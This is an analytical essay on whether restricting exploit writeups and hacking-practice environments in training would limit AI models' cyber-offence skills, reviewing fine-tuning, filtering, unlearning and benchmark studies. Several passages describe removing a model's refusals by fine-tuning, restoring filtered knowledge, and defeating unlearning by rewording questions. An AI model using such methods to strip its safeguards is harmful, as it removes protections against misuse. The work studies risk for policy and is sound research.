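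Practice might only make a model more reliable at what it can already do, as results from a small maths model in *DeepSeekMath* suggested. If so, the original model should catch up when it gets more tries. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model in *Cyber-Zero* solved 2.0% of the university-level tasks with one try and 3.0% with two. After training, it solved 7.7% and 9.6%. The original model was still behind after five tries. This is some evidence that the training added new skill, but five tries are too few to be sure.

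### Practising against a target

In the contest experiments, the small models learned from finished sessions and never attacked anything during training. According to *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, the reason for adding reinforcement learning as a second stage is that an agent has to recover from its own dead ends, and another model's successful sessions may contain few of them.

In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) used both exploit data and hacking practice to train an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. They collected more than 500 public walkthroughs and had another model make up the reasoning behind each command. The resulting dataset had about 14,000 steps. In the first stage, the DeepSeek model earned a reward for choosing the same command as the expert. In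 the second, it practised on InterCode-CTF and earned rewards for commands that ran and for finding the flag.

They then tested it on AutoPenBench, which has 33 penetration-testing tasks, and on Cybench. A task counted as solved if any of three tries succeeded. They also trained versions with parts of the recipe missing:

| Training | AutoPenBench, of 33 | Cybench, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
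| Supervised fine-tuning on walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
| RL on walkthroughs only | 3 | 5 |
| RL in the contest environment only | 3 | 4 |
| Both RL stages | 8 | 6 |

Going from one solved AutoPenBench task to eight, or from 3.0% to 24.2%, is impressive for such a small model. If the difference between three and eight is also real, the two kinds of material work much better together than apart, and a limit could succeed by making just one of them scarce. That conflicts with the Amazon results, where either kind alone gave most of the benefit. I give the Amazon results more weight because they rest on 323 tasks and three model sizes, while a few lucky runs could change the AutoPenBench result. Kong and colleagues also report beating GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, but only by one task.

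Supervised fine-tuning had no effect here, although it worked well in the Amazon experiments. This may be because expert walkthroughs tend to leave out mistakes, while the Amazon sessions include errors and recoveries. The training and test material may also overlap, since many of the walkthroughs came from Hack The Box, which supplied some of Cybench's challenges.

Larger models now get this kind of practice too. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a 2026 example, in which Xiaomi trained a model on OSS-Fuzz bugs. The Xiaomi team calls triggering a given bug a foundational skill for exploit development, privilege escalation and CTF challenges. That is plausible, and it explains why a developer would pay for the practice. But cybersecurity was only one part of the model's training, so the finished model's hacking skill doesn't show how much the cybersecurity tasks contributed. To measure their contribution,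 Xiaomi would have to train a second version without them.

### OpenAI's attempt to make an open model dangerous

The largest model used in an experiment designed to test this question is gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

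The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which worked almost completely. Then they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to train it on high-school, university and ungraded contest challenges. They used Cybench to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional challenges and five cyber ranges for the final test.

Even after this training, gpt-oss-120b performed worse than o3, a more capable general model that OpenAI had released earlier that year. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" in cybersecurity. Its rules assume that a model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the trained model did not reach High either. OpenAI was judging its own product, and the result helped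 justify the release.

The result seems to count against a limit on inputs, because a well-funded team used some of the best methods available to add hacking practice to a strong model, and o3, a better general model, still outperformed it. But the comparison was useful for judging whether the release was safe, and it does not isolate how much the practice added. OpenAI may have given o3 hacking practice too. The practice material was also narrow. Contest challenges are much simpler than a company's network, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that even their cyber ranges fall short of real networks. A similar attempt with the hundreds of thousands of environments that Bugcrowd now advertises might produce a different result.

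The team also briefly tried supervised fine-tuning and better tools around the model, but both had minimal effect on hacking skill. They had not expected further training to change the model dramatically, since gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks. The small Qwen models probably had more left to learn.

### Defensive training on the same catalogue

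Some training that uses vulnerability data contains no attacks. For *Minerva*, Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026) built 32,000 threat-analysis exercises. In a typical exercise, the model reads a vulnerability's catalogue entry and names the type of weakness or works out its severity score, and a program checks the answer. The team used reinforcement learning to train four open models with three to eight billion weights. Their full method raised the average score on 12 benchmarks by 15.8 percentage points.

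None of those benchmarks involves attacking anything. Identifying the kind of weakness behind a flaw is an early step in exploiting it, so the training could help an attacker a little, but the experiment does not test this. Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest of the four models before training, gained between 12 and 35 points on the five benchmarks most like the training exercises, while its changes on the other seven ranged from a slight fall to a gain of about six points. Such uneven carryover to other defensive work makes a large effect on attacks seem unlikely. The gains on four of the first five benchmarks may also be slightly too high, because the team chose which version of each model to keep partly by using examples that reappeared in those four tests.

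A limit on exploit data would probably not cover this training, and it shouldn't. A rule broad enough to cover every exercise built on vulnerability descriptions would also stop Minerva, with little obvious benefit.

### Training a small model or switching to a larger one

Someone who wants a better hacking model can also just use a larger general one. The same experiments allow a rough comparison:

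| Test | Small model, no added training | Same model after hacking training | Larger general model, no added training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit drafts for remote code execution, of 26 points | 6.6 (Qwen3-8B) | 9.4 | 10.4 (Qwen3-30B) |
| 323 contest challenges | 13.3% (Qwen3-8B) | 18.9% or 23.2% | 22.0% (Qwen3-32B) |
| AutoPenBench, three tries | 3.0% (DeepSeek's 8B) | 24.2% | 9.1% or 12.1% (Qwen3-32B) |
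| Cybench, three tries | 7.5% (DeepSeek's 8B) | 15.0% | 5.0% (Qwen3-32B) |

The larger model did better than the trained one at drafting exploits. On the contest challenges, hacking training helped about as much as using a model four times the size. Training helped much more than size on the last two tests, but those are also the smallest tests. Size does not always help, as Qwen3-14B scored slightly lower than Qwen3-8B on the exploit drafts.

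Hacking training raised scores more than switching to a newer model of the same size did. *Cyber-Zero* includes results for Qwen2.5, the generation before Qwen3. Moving from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised the contest score from 14.9% to 20.1% at 14 billion weights and brought no improvement at 32 billion. Fine-tuning the Qwen2.5 models on simulated sessions added about five to eleven percentage points.

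A developer can use a larger model and also train it on hacking material, because larger models benefit from that training too. A limit on the material would remove only the gains from training, which on these numbers are worth roughly one step in model size. That loss matters to somebody who can only run a small model, but much less to a company that moves to a larger model anyway, or to anyone who can download that model later.

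The Amazon team also tested two models that other researchers had fine-tuned for software repair. The larger solved 12.7% of the contest challenges, compared with 23.2% for its general-purpose relative, and the smaller solved none. The team concluded that skill in repairing code does not carry over to hacking. But the smaller model failed because it no longer followed basic instructions, so the result may show only that narrow training had damaged it. After fine-tuning on the hacking sessions, both models scored about the same as their general-purpose relatives.

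### Do the gains reach unfamiliar targets?

Both Amazon training sets improved performance on challenges that the models had not seen, so the models did not simply memorise answers. Kong and colleagues' model practised on high-school contest tasks and improved on a different kind of task, penetration tests, some of which use known flaws in real software. Variety seems to help, as scores rose when the simulated sessions covered more challenges and when there were more sessions per challenge. Going from one session per challenge to three raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on the university-level tasks from 5.7% to 9.9%.

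All of these targets still have a solution that someone has already found. The model starts with the information that a flaw exists and, usually, what kind of prize to look for. An attacker facing an ordinary company network has neither piece of information and must also avoid being noticed. None of the small-model experiments measured whether added training helps to find new flaws in current software or to get past defenders who are watching. The Cisco study is a reason not to assume that it does, because the gains did not extend even to path traversal, another well-known type of flaw, on which performance dropped.

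### From small models to the largest ones

The gains did not shrink as model size increased within the range the Amazon team tested. Among the Qwen3 models, recorded sessions added 5.6 points at eight billion weights and 9.9 at 32 billion, while simulated sessions added between nine and eleven points at every size. The gains for Qwen2.5 were less regular and were largest at 14 billion weights. Applying these figures to the largest models of 2026 would be a long extrapolation.

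There are good reasons to expect a different result for the strongest models. Most of the small models learned from the sessions or reasoning of a stronger model. A developer with the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from, so it has to rely on practice in environments hard enough that its model sometimes fails. The contest tasks that helped Qwen3-8B would teach such a model almost nothing. OpenAI's poor results with supervised fine-tuning also suggest that the easy gains run out as general training improves. The experiments with imitation therefore apply mainly to developers trying to catch up. To slow those developers, a limit would have to cover sessions recorded from other AI models as well as human writeups and published exploits.

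The models in these experiments all had some hacking ability before the added training. Qwen3-8B could solve four in ten of the high-school challenges before the Amazon team trained it, and its original training text very likely included public writeups and exploits. Adding a few hundred sessions to such a model measures the effect of a little more material, while a treaty that kept the material out from the start would remove much more. The treaty's effect could be larger than these gains if models learn the basics of hacking from that material, or smaller if they learn the same things from ordinary programming text.

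## Experiments that remove knowledge from training

Some experiments delete text on a subject before training and then measure what the model can no longer do. They are the closest tests of a treaty that keeps material out of training. Deleting text has worked well for biological threats and medicine, but there appears to be no good public experiment on hacking. Hacking is probably a harder case because much of it is reasoning about code.

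### How filtering works

Researchers call the deletion *filtering*. They collect labelled examples of the text they want to remove and use them to train a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely a document is to be of the unwanted kind. They run the classifier on the whole pretraining collection and drop every document that scores above some threshold. Then they train one model from scratch on what remains and another of the same size on the full collection. Comparing the two models shows how much the removed text contributed. Since every comparison takes at least two complete training runs, most of the models in these studies are small.

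A filter with a low threshold catches more of the unwanted text but also discards more harmless text. Ana's writeup of the flaw in the telescope program would be easy to catch. A tutorial on how web programmers should check that a record belongs to the person asking for it is harder to classify, because an attacker can learn what to try from the same advice.

### Removing text about biological threats

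In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, a large size for such an experiment. As a proxy for dangerous material, they used facts about viruses and laboratory methods that overlap with weapons work but are harmless in themselves.

The filter first checked each pretraining document against a list of terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A classifier could then read the rest and keep the harmless ones. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training, so a treaty that required filtering would add little to a developer's costs.

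The researchers preferred to remove too much text rather than too little. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the list had flagged, or 8.4% of the main collection and 9.4% of a smaller one used at the end of training. A milder filter used the classifier on the smaller collection and dropped 5.0% of it. The researchers trained every model on 550 billion tokens, repeating a little text for the filtered models to reach that total.

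WMDP-Bio, the standard public set of multiple-choice questions for testing this knowledge, was a poor measure in its original form because always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than guessing on that version, and they scored below an otherwise identical unfiltered model on the remaining multiple-choice questions. They showed no apparent loss outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar result with their own classifier and models, removing information about weapons without otherwise making the models worse.

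The researchers also tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models improved but remained well below the level of the matching unfiltered model, whereas earlier safeguards, applied after pretraining, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Still, the whole attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to do that could easily continue for longer.

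The experiment does not show whether filtering would stop a strong model from carrying out a complicated task. The models were weaker than other open models of their size, and they were tested only on their knowledge of facts.

### Filtering word by word

Removing whole documents from training data also removes harmless text, and it can miss short pieces of unwanted text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites this case as a reason to filter single tokens. The model processes the whole page but is not trained on the tokens that a classifier has marked. A stricter version also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never processes them.

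The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because even small models can learn enough of it to measure. They wanted the models to retain knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and compared their *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text.

The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text about as badly as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, it did about as badly as an ordinary model trained with one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one wrote in a free answer that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly reduced the models' performance in biology but had no measurable effect in other sciences or the humanities.

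The effect grew with model size. If the same held for hacking, a limit on exploit data would affect the most powerful models most, which is what a treaty's drafters would want. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn from the few passages the filter misses or from examples in its prompt.

The filter also depends heavily on accurate labels. When the researchers deliberately flipped some of the classifier's decisions, even a small rise in errors made filtering much less effective. A poor classifier can still work if it removes text very aggressively and the model is large, but the model then gets worse at everything else. Medicine is fairly easy to separate from other subjects, but Rathi and Radford consider filtering hard to get right for dual-use information, which serves both harmful and legitimate purposes. Most exploit data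 is dual-use.

### What researchers have tried on hacking

The closest controlled experiment is in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), which treated cybersecurity research papers as one of four removable subjects, alongside virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The security papers made up about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and other papers. The researchers compared ordinary filtering with their own method, in which a small add-on module learns most of what is specific to each subject and can be deleted later. Both methods made the models worse at the removed subjects and barely affected the rest, and this difference widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

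That is encouraging for a limit, but the measure was again loss on text. A model that predicts security papers badly may still be able to break into a computer, especially if it was trained on a lot of code. Academic papers are also only a small part of exploit data, and a model trained without them may still have been trained on many writeups from elsewhere. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the developer Moonshot AI has compared a product with and without cyber training material on an actual hacking test, but that the test was the company's own and nobody has verified the result.

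There is more work on *unlearning*, which tries to remove or suppress particular knowledge in a finished model. The usual test is WMDP-Cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. The method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered one seven-billion-weight model's score from 43.1% to 26.5%, while its score on a general exam fell by less than one point. Taken at face value, these results mean the method removed nearly all the tested knowledge with little loss of general ability.

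The questions are much too weak to support that conclusion. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a manual check of 128 of them, in which 20 were judged not to test dangerous knowledge at all. One was about which command compresses files. The paper estimates that removing only the dangerous knowledge from its model would leave a score of about 30%, so a score near 25% may mean that harmless knowledge was removed too. Some of the supposedly dangerous answers are just as useful to defenders. One example in *AGT^AO* (2026) is that Windows does not store a password longer than 15 characters as an LM hash, an old format that is easy to crack. An administrator has at least as much reason to know this as an intruder does.

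Unlearning can also damage neighbouring knowledge or leave the unwanted knowledge recoverable. A model treated with the crudest method tested in *AGT^AO* answered an ordinary question about software testing with a jumble of words. In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025), one method cut the WMDP-Cyber score to 30%, but rewording the questions raised it to between 33% and 42%. None of these tests required the model to attack anything, so they provide little evidence about whether removing exploit data would reduce hacking skill.

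### Is hacking knowledge or skill?

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training text. They do not expect it to work for general tendencies such as rudeness, which need no precise knowledge. Whether their success with biology would extend to hacking therefore depends on how much of hacking is precise knowledge from a small literature. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, defines a cybersecurity capability as applying security knowledge and know-how to reach a goal. The mix of knowledge and know-how varies a good deal between attacks.

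Exploiting the flaw in the telescope program takes almost no special knowledge. A model that understands logins and web addresses could guess the attack and check the guess against the page that comes back. In biology, by contrast, nobody can deduce which mutations turned up in a particular animal study, and a model that has never read the paper cannot repeat the study to find out. With software, a model can make up for missing knowledge through easy trial and error, and none of the controlled experiments above removed the environments where models practise it.

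A reader raised a related objection to *Deep Ignorance* in a discussion under *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts by the study's lead author. The reader argued that a clever enough model could reconstruct dangerous knowledge from general science, and that only weakening its general reasoning would prevent this. The objection is still speculative for biology but much stronger for code, since in a small test CVE-GENIE rebuilt most of the easy flaws from a description and the source code.

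Attack and defence also share vocabulary and reasoning, so training a model to lose one can damage the other, according to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026). Classifiers can pick out cybersecurity text. *RedSage* (2026) trained one to find such text in a huge web collection and used the results to train a model for security work. Somebody else could use a similar classifier to remove the text. But a filter that removed the whole subject would also remove advice on writing safe programs, and the resulting model might well write more programs like the one with the missing check.

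A model with tools can also look up what it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by giving filtered models 1,000 questions, each with the summary of a paper that contained the answer, and the models did well. The team added a safeguard that made models bad at using such passages, but fine-tuning combined with the passages defeated every defence they tried. In 2025 they thought looking things up was a limited danger, because a person who could find the paper could read it. O'Brien has since changed his mind. He says that he can program and still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. An exploit writeup likewise becomes more dangerous when a model can carry out the attack for someone who would never have got round to it.

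Removing exploit data may have some effect on attacks against harder targets. Modern browsers and phones have several layers of protection, and getting past them can take techniques that appear mainly in conference talks, specialist blogs and a few published exploits. A model could in principle reinvent these techniques, but human experts took years to develop them. This knowledge looks much more like the biology that O'Brien and colleagues filtered. Some indirect evidence also suggests that the supply of text matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes AI's particular strength at finding flaws in public code to large training datasets, though much of that data is presumably ordinary code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that a lack of hacking text in training may explain why one strong general model is weak at exploits.

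O'Brien calls filtering out offensive knowledge without harming ordinary software skills "plausibly difficult", but adds that he once thought the same about biology. The arguments suggest that filtering would probably do little to stop a model from finding flaws in ordinary web programs, which mostly takes reading the code, but might do noticeably more to hinder attacks on well-protected software. Someone could test this at the scale of *Deep Ignorance* by training one model on unfiltered data and another on the same data without writeups and exploits but with ordinary code, then giving both the same easy and hard targets.

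### Putting the knowledge back

Even if filtering worked for hard targets, someone with the model's weights could fine-tune the missing knowledge back in. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much text this takes, again using medicine as the stand-in. They removed the most medical fifth of a training collection, then counted how many tokens of medical papers a model trained on the rest needed to predict such papers as well as an otherwise identical model trained on the full collection. They also tried *suppression*, which follows every fiftieth step of ordinary training with a step that pushes the model away from predicting medical text.

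| Treatment of a model with about one billion weights | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of one novel. Suppression raised the requirement twentyfold, to two million tokens, and its advantage grew with model size. But two million tokens is still only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and Glarou and Jaggi call these amounts small.

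These figures are compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, where 305 million tokens were not enough to undo filtering, because the two studies measured different things. A model can quickly get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, but to answer questions about biological threats it has to learn many separate facts. Nobody has measured which pattern hacking follows. Material for fine-tuning a model on hacking is already available. The cleaned-up Exploit-DB examples that Chen and colleagues used come to roughly 30 million tokens, which is 300 times what undid document filtering in medicine and a tenth of what failed to undo it in biology.

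O'Brien and colleagues hoped that attackers' main obstacle would be getting good fine-tuning data. They cite a cost of more than $200,000 to create the WMDP tests and accompanying documents, and expect truly dangerous biological data to be even harder to assemble. This obstacle is weaker for hacking, where so much material is already public. Filtering has the best chance of removing specialised techniques, but these may also be the easiest to restore, because training on a small literature takes little time. As of 2026, O'Brien thinks that filtering alone cannot make a model with public weights safe, and that even aggressive filtering will stop working as models improve.

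If a developer keeps a model's weights private, only the developer can fine-tune them freely. Rathi and Radford found that a filtered model regains most of the missing ability early in retraining. They present this as an advantage, because a company could offer a filtered model to the public and a full one to trusted customers. A government that had accepted a limit could retrain a model in the same way to restore its hacking skill, either in secret or soon after leaving the agreement.

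## What released models show about general coding skill and specific cyber training

The experiments on adding and removing training material mostly used small models, or subjects other than hacking. The evidence on the strongest models is only indirect, and comes from developers' descriptions of how they trained a model and testers' measurements of how well it hacks. Anthropic provides the most material for comparison, because between April and September 2026 it announced a series of models, described the hacking-related training of each differently, and put most of them through the same tests.

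These comparisons are uncontrolled because the models differ in size, age and general ability as well as in hacking training. Most of the scores come from system cards, the reports a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, so Anthropic was usually testing its own models.

### Two explanations for Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, giving access only to selected organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working exploits for many of those flaws, with little human help.

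Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench contest challenges that Anthropic gave it, in each of ten tries. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce a known flaw from a description, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The gap was much larger on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known flaws in which the model is given an input that triggers a flaw and has to turn it into an attack that runs unauthorised code on the target. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own runs, with two hours per task and the target's optional defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times.

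Anthropic says that it did not explicitly train the model to hack, and that the skill followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy (the ability to keep working on a long task without help). If that is right, states could hold back AI hacking only by holding back AI programming too, which weakens the case for a limit on training inputs.

The rival explanation is that Anthropic trained the model with reinforcement learning on hacking tasks, and that this produced most of the jump. Hacking suits this kind of training well because targets are plentiful and success is easy to check. Anthropic already had the necessary software from training its models to write code, and it could easily turn its regular safety tests of hacking skill into practice tasks. The company's recruitment for a Cybersecurity RL team shows that it includes such tasks in some training runs, but not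 which runs.

The pattern of the gains also supports this explanation. A larger model with more pretraining normally gets somewhat better at everything. Mythos Preview improved sharply at hacking, a good deal at coding, and less in most other subjects. A spike in one skill usually comes from targeted practice. If practice was the cause, limiting hacking environments could have a real effect. But competitors could also catch up without a model as large as Mythos Preview, because they would mainly need good environments.

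The spike is weaker evidence than it looks, because most exploit tests count only finished exploits. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. If a model improves from getting each step right 65% of the time to 96.5%, an increase of about half, the share of exploits it finishes rises about fiftyfold, from about 1% to 70%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a public model released in May, compares it with Mythos Preview on a test using version 147 of the Firefox browser. The model receives a set of crashes found by Opus 4.6 and has to build an exploit that copies a secret file. It works against Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's outer layers of protection. Opus 4.8 gained at least partial control in 68.8% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 86.8%, but Opus 4.8 produced a full exploit in only 8.8% of attempts, compared with 70.8%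 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that almost all of Mythos Preview's successful runs used the same two bugs, so the 250 attempts are far from 250 separate pieces of evidence.

According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an early internal version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the version that partners received in April was much better. Since reinforcement learning follows pretraining, the improvement probably came from the later stages of training rather than the model's size. That fits both the rival explanation and Anthropic's, since reinforcement learning on ordinary programming could also have had this effect.

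The two explanations may also differ less than they seem to, because "explicitly" can be read narrowly. Anthropic's job advertisement presents its hacking environments as defensive training, but a model that practises repairing flaws also learns a great deal about how they work. A company could train a model this way and truthfully say that it never trained the model to attack. Negotiators would have to decide whether a treaty's limits cover such training.

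Anthropic could settle most of the dispute by repeating the later stages of training from the same pretrained model, once with every security task and once without any, and running both versions on ExploitGym. More easily, it could test the copies it saved during training to see whether hacking skill rose faster than coding skill when the security tasks began. An outside auditor with the full list of training tasks could at least establish whether it included security tasks. Without Anthropic's help, somebody could train a weaker open model intensively on realistic hacking environments. If it reached the level of Mythos Preview, practice would probably be the main cause of the skill. OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss-120b suggests otherwise, since a better general model still beat it after hacking practice, but that practice used contest challenges rather than realistic environments.

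Copying published exploits can't explain everything Mythos Preview did. ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. For one flaw, from 2023, the public exploits worked only some of the time, but Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote an almost perfectly reliable one. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the benchmark, had once discussed the same approach with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complicated. Lee knew of no public information on the technique. Removing exploit text from training seemed most promising for specialised techniques like this, but the model apparently worked this one out for itself. This is a single case, and the model had probably read about many related exploits.

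### Epoch's cyber index and general ability

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index to see whether Mythos Preview was unusual. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

The index tracks hacking skill over time, not against general ability, so it gives only indirect evidence of how closely the two are linked. A steady rise over more than a year, across models from several developers, would fit hacking improving along with other skills. It would also fit every developer adding a little more hacking practice to each model.

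General ability seems to have jumped at the same moment. The system card for Mythos Preview describes an upward bend in Anthropic's own index of general capability at that model, though the size of the bend varied a good deal with the choice of data. Anthropic traced the bend to particular advances by its human researchers. A model that is ahead of the trend in general ability should also be ahead in hacking, even with no special practice, so the seven months can't all be credited to hacking environments. Finding out how much of the seven months general ability doesn't explain would require plotting each model's hacking score against its score on ordinary programming, which Epoch AI's analysis didn't do.

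The index also mostly measures exploit building. Epoch AI had only looser evidence on finding flaws, and that evidence suggests Mythos Preview was a smaller advance there. The number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations reported in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model at the time, and more searching finds more bugs. AISLE, a security company, claims that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of open-source software, had already used other AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

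If most good coding models can already find flaws, limiting hacking material would do little to curb that ability. It could do more to curb their ability to write exploits, where models differ much more.

### Opus 4.7 and the attempt to hold hacking back

About a week after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public. The company wrote in the announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking skill, which means lowering that skill without lowering its other skills. Anthropic did not explain the method. It may have left hacking text or hacking practice out of the training, or trained the model to do worse at hacking tasks.

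The result depends on which score is used for the previous model, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, a clear improvement on the 67% that Anthropic first published for Opus 4.6. By that comparison, the effort seems to have failed. But Anthropic later revised the Opus 4.6 figure, and Epoch AI now uses 74%, slightly above Opus 4.7's score.

| Model | Release | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Before April 2026 | 67%, later revised to 74% |
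| Mythos Preview | April, restricted | 83.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | April | 73.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | May | 78.8% |

By the revised figure, hacking skill did not change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, while programming improved. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, also described the two models' hacking skill as similar. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* describes a notable gain in advanced software engineering, with the largest improvements on the hardest tasks. So it may be possible to improve a model's programming without improving its hacking, at least for one release.

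Other tests complicate this. Opus 4.6 produced a Firefox exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, and Opus 4.7 did so in 1.2% of attempts, which is slightly better but still very low. In a third test, using smart contracts (small programs that hold digital money), Cheng and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 could steal from one contract that no other model except Mythos Preview could. Anthropic did not release a version of Opus 4.7 without the reduction, so nobody outside the company can tell how much its hacking skill would otherwise have risen, if at all.

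Whatever Anthropic did had a small effect in absolute terms. The model still reproduced nearly three-quarters of known flaws on the first try, which makes it a capable hacking tool. About six weeks later, Opus 4.8 scored almost six points higher on CyberGym, and its rate of full Firefox exploits was 8.8%, compared with 1.2% for the earlier model. The two models scored about the same on a test that starts with no known flaw. Anthropic may have dropped the effort by then, or general progress may have outweighed its effect.

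### Opus 5 against Mythos 5

Two later Anthropic models allow a better comparison. In June Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and in July it released Claude Opus 5 to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that the company "did not deliberately train" it on cybersecurity tasks and that any such skill probably came from general improvement. Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on many tests outside hacking, so the two are close in general ability.

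That Mythos 5 received hacking practice is only a guess, so comparing it with Opus 5 is not a neat experiment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes training that could fit almost any modern model: public web text, public and private datasets, and text written by other models, followed by fine-tuning. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's size, training data and training methods as undisclosed. The main reason to suspect hacking practice is that Anthropic specifically rules it out for Opus 5.

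The July card gives results for both models and for Opus 4.8, with the safeguards that normally block hacking requests turned off. Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test has about 830 targets, each an entry point into a fully patched open-source program. The model must find a new flaw, with no hint about where to look, and then take control of the program. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, simulates whole attacks on a network with staff and monitoring. The last column gives the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed.

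| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete takeovers | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| ExploitBench: average steps reached, of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox 147: full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
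| CyScenarioBench: attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Opus 5 was practically equal to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but trailed it on every test of exploiting them, by widely varying margins. Anthropic calls it "substantially behind", which is fair for Firefox and OSS-Fuzz but somewhat overstates the gap on ExploitBench. The OSS-Fuzz takeovers are also few enough that luck could have affected the comparison. On ExploitGym, Anthropic describes Opus 5 as a substantial improvement on Opus 4.8 that came close to Mythos 5 when each had two hours per task.

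If Anthropic's statement about Opus 5 is accurate, general training was enough to raise the share of attempts that produced a full Firefox exploit from 9% to 52% within two months. A limit on hacking environments would not have prevented that. It might have prevented roughly the further rise to Mythos 5's 88% if that whole difference came from hacking practice, but some of it surely has other causes.

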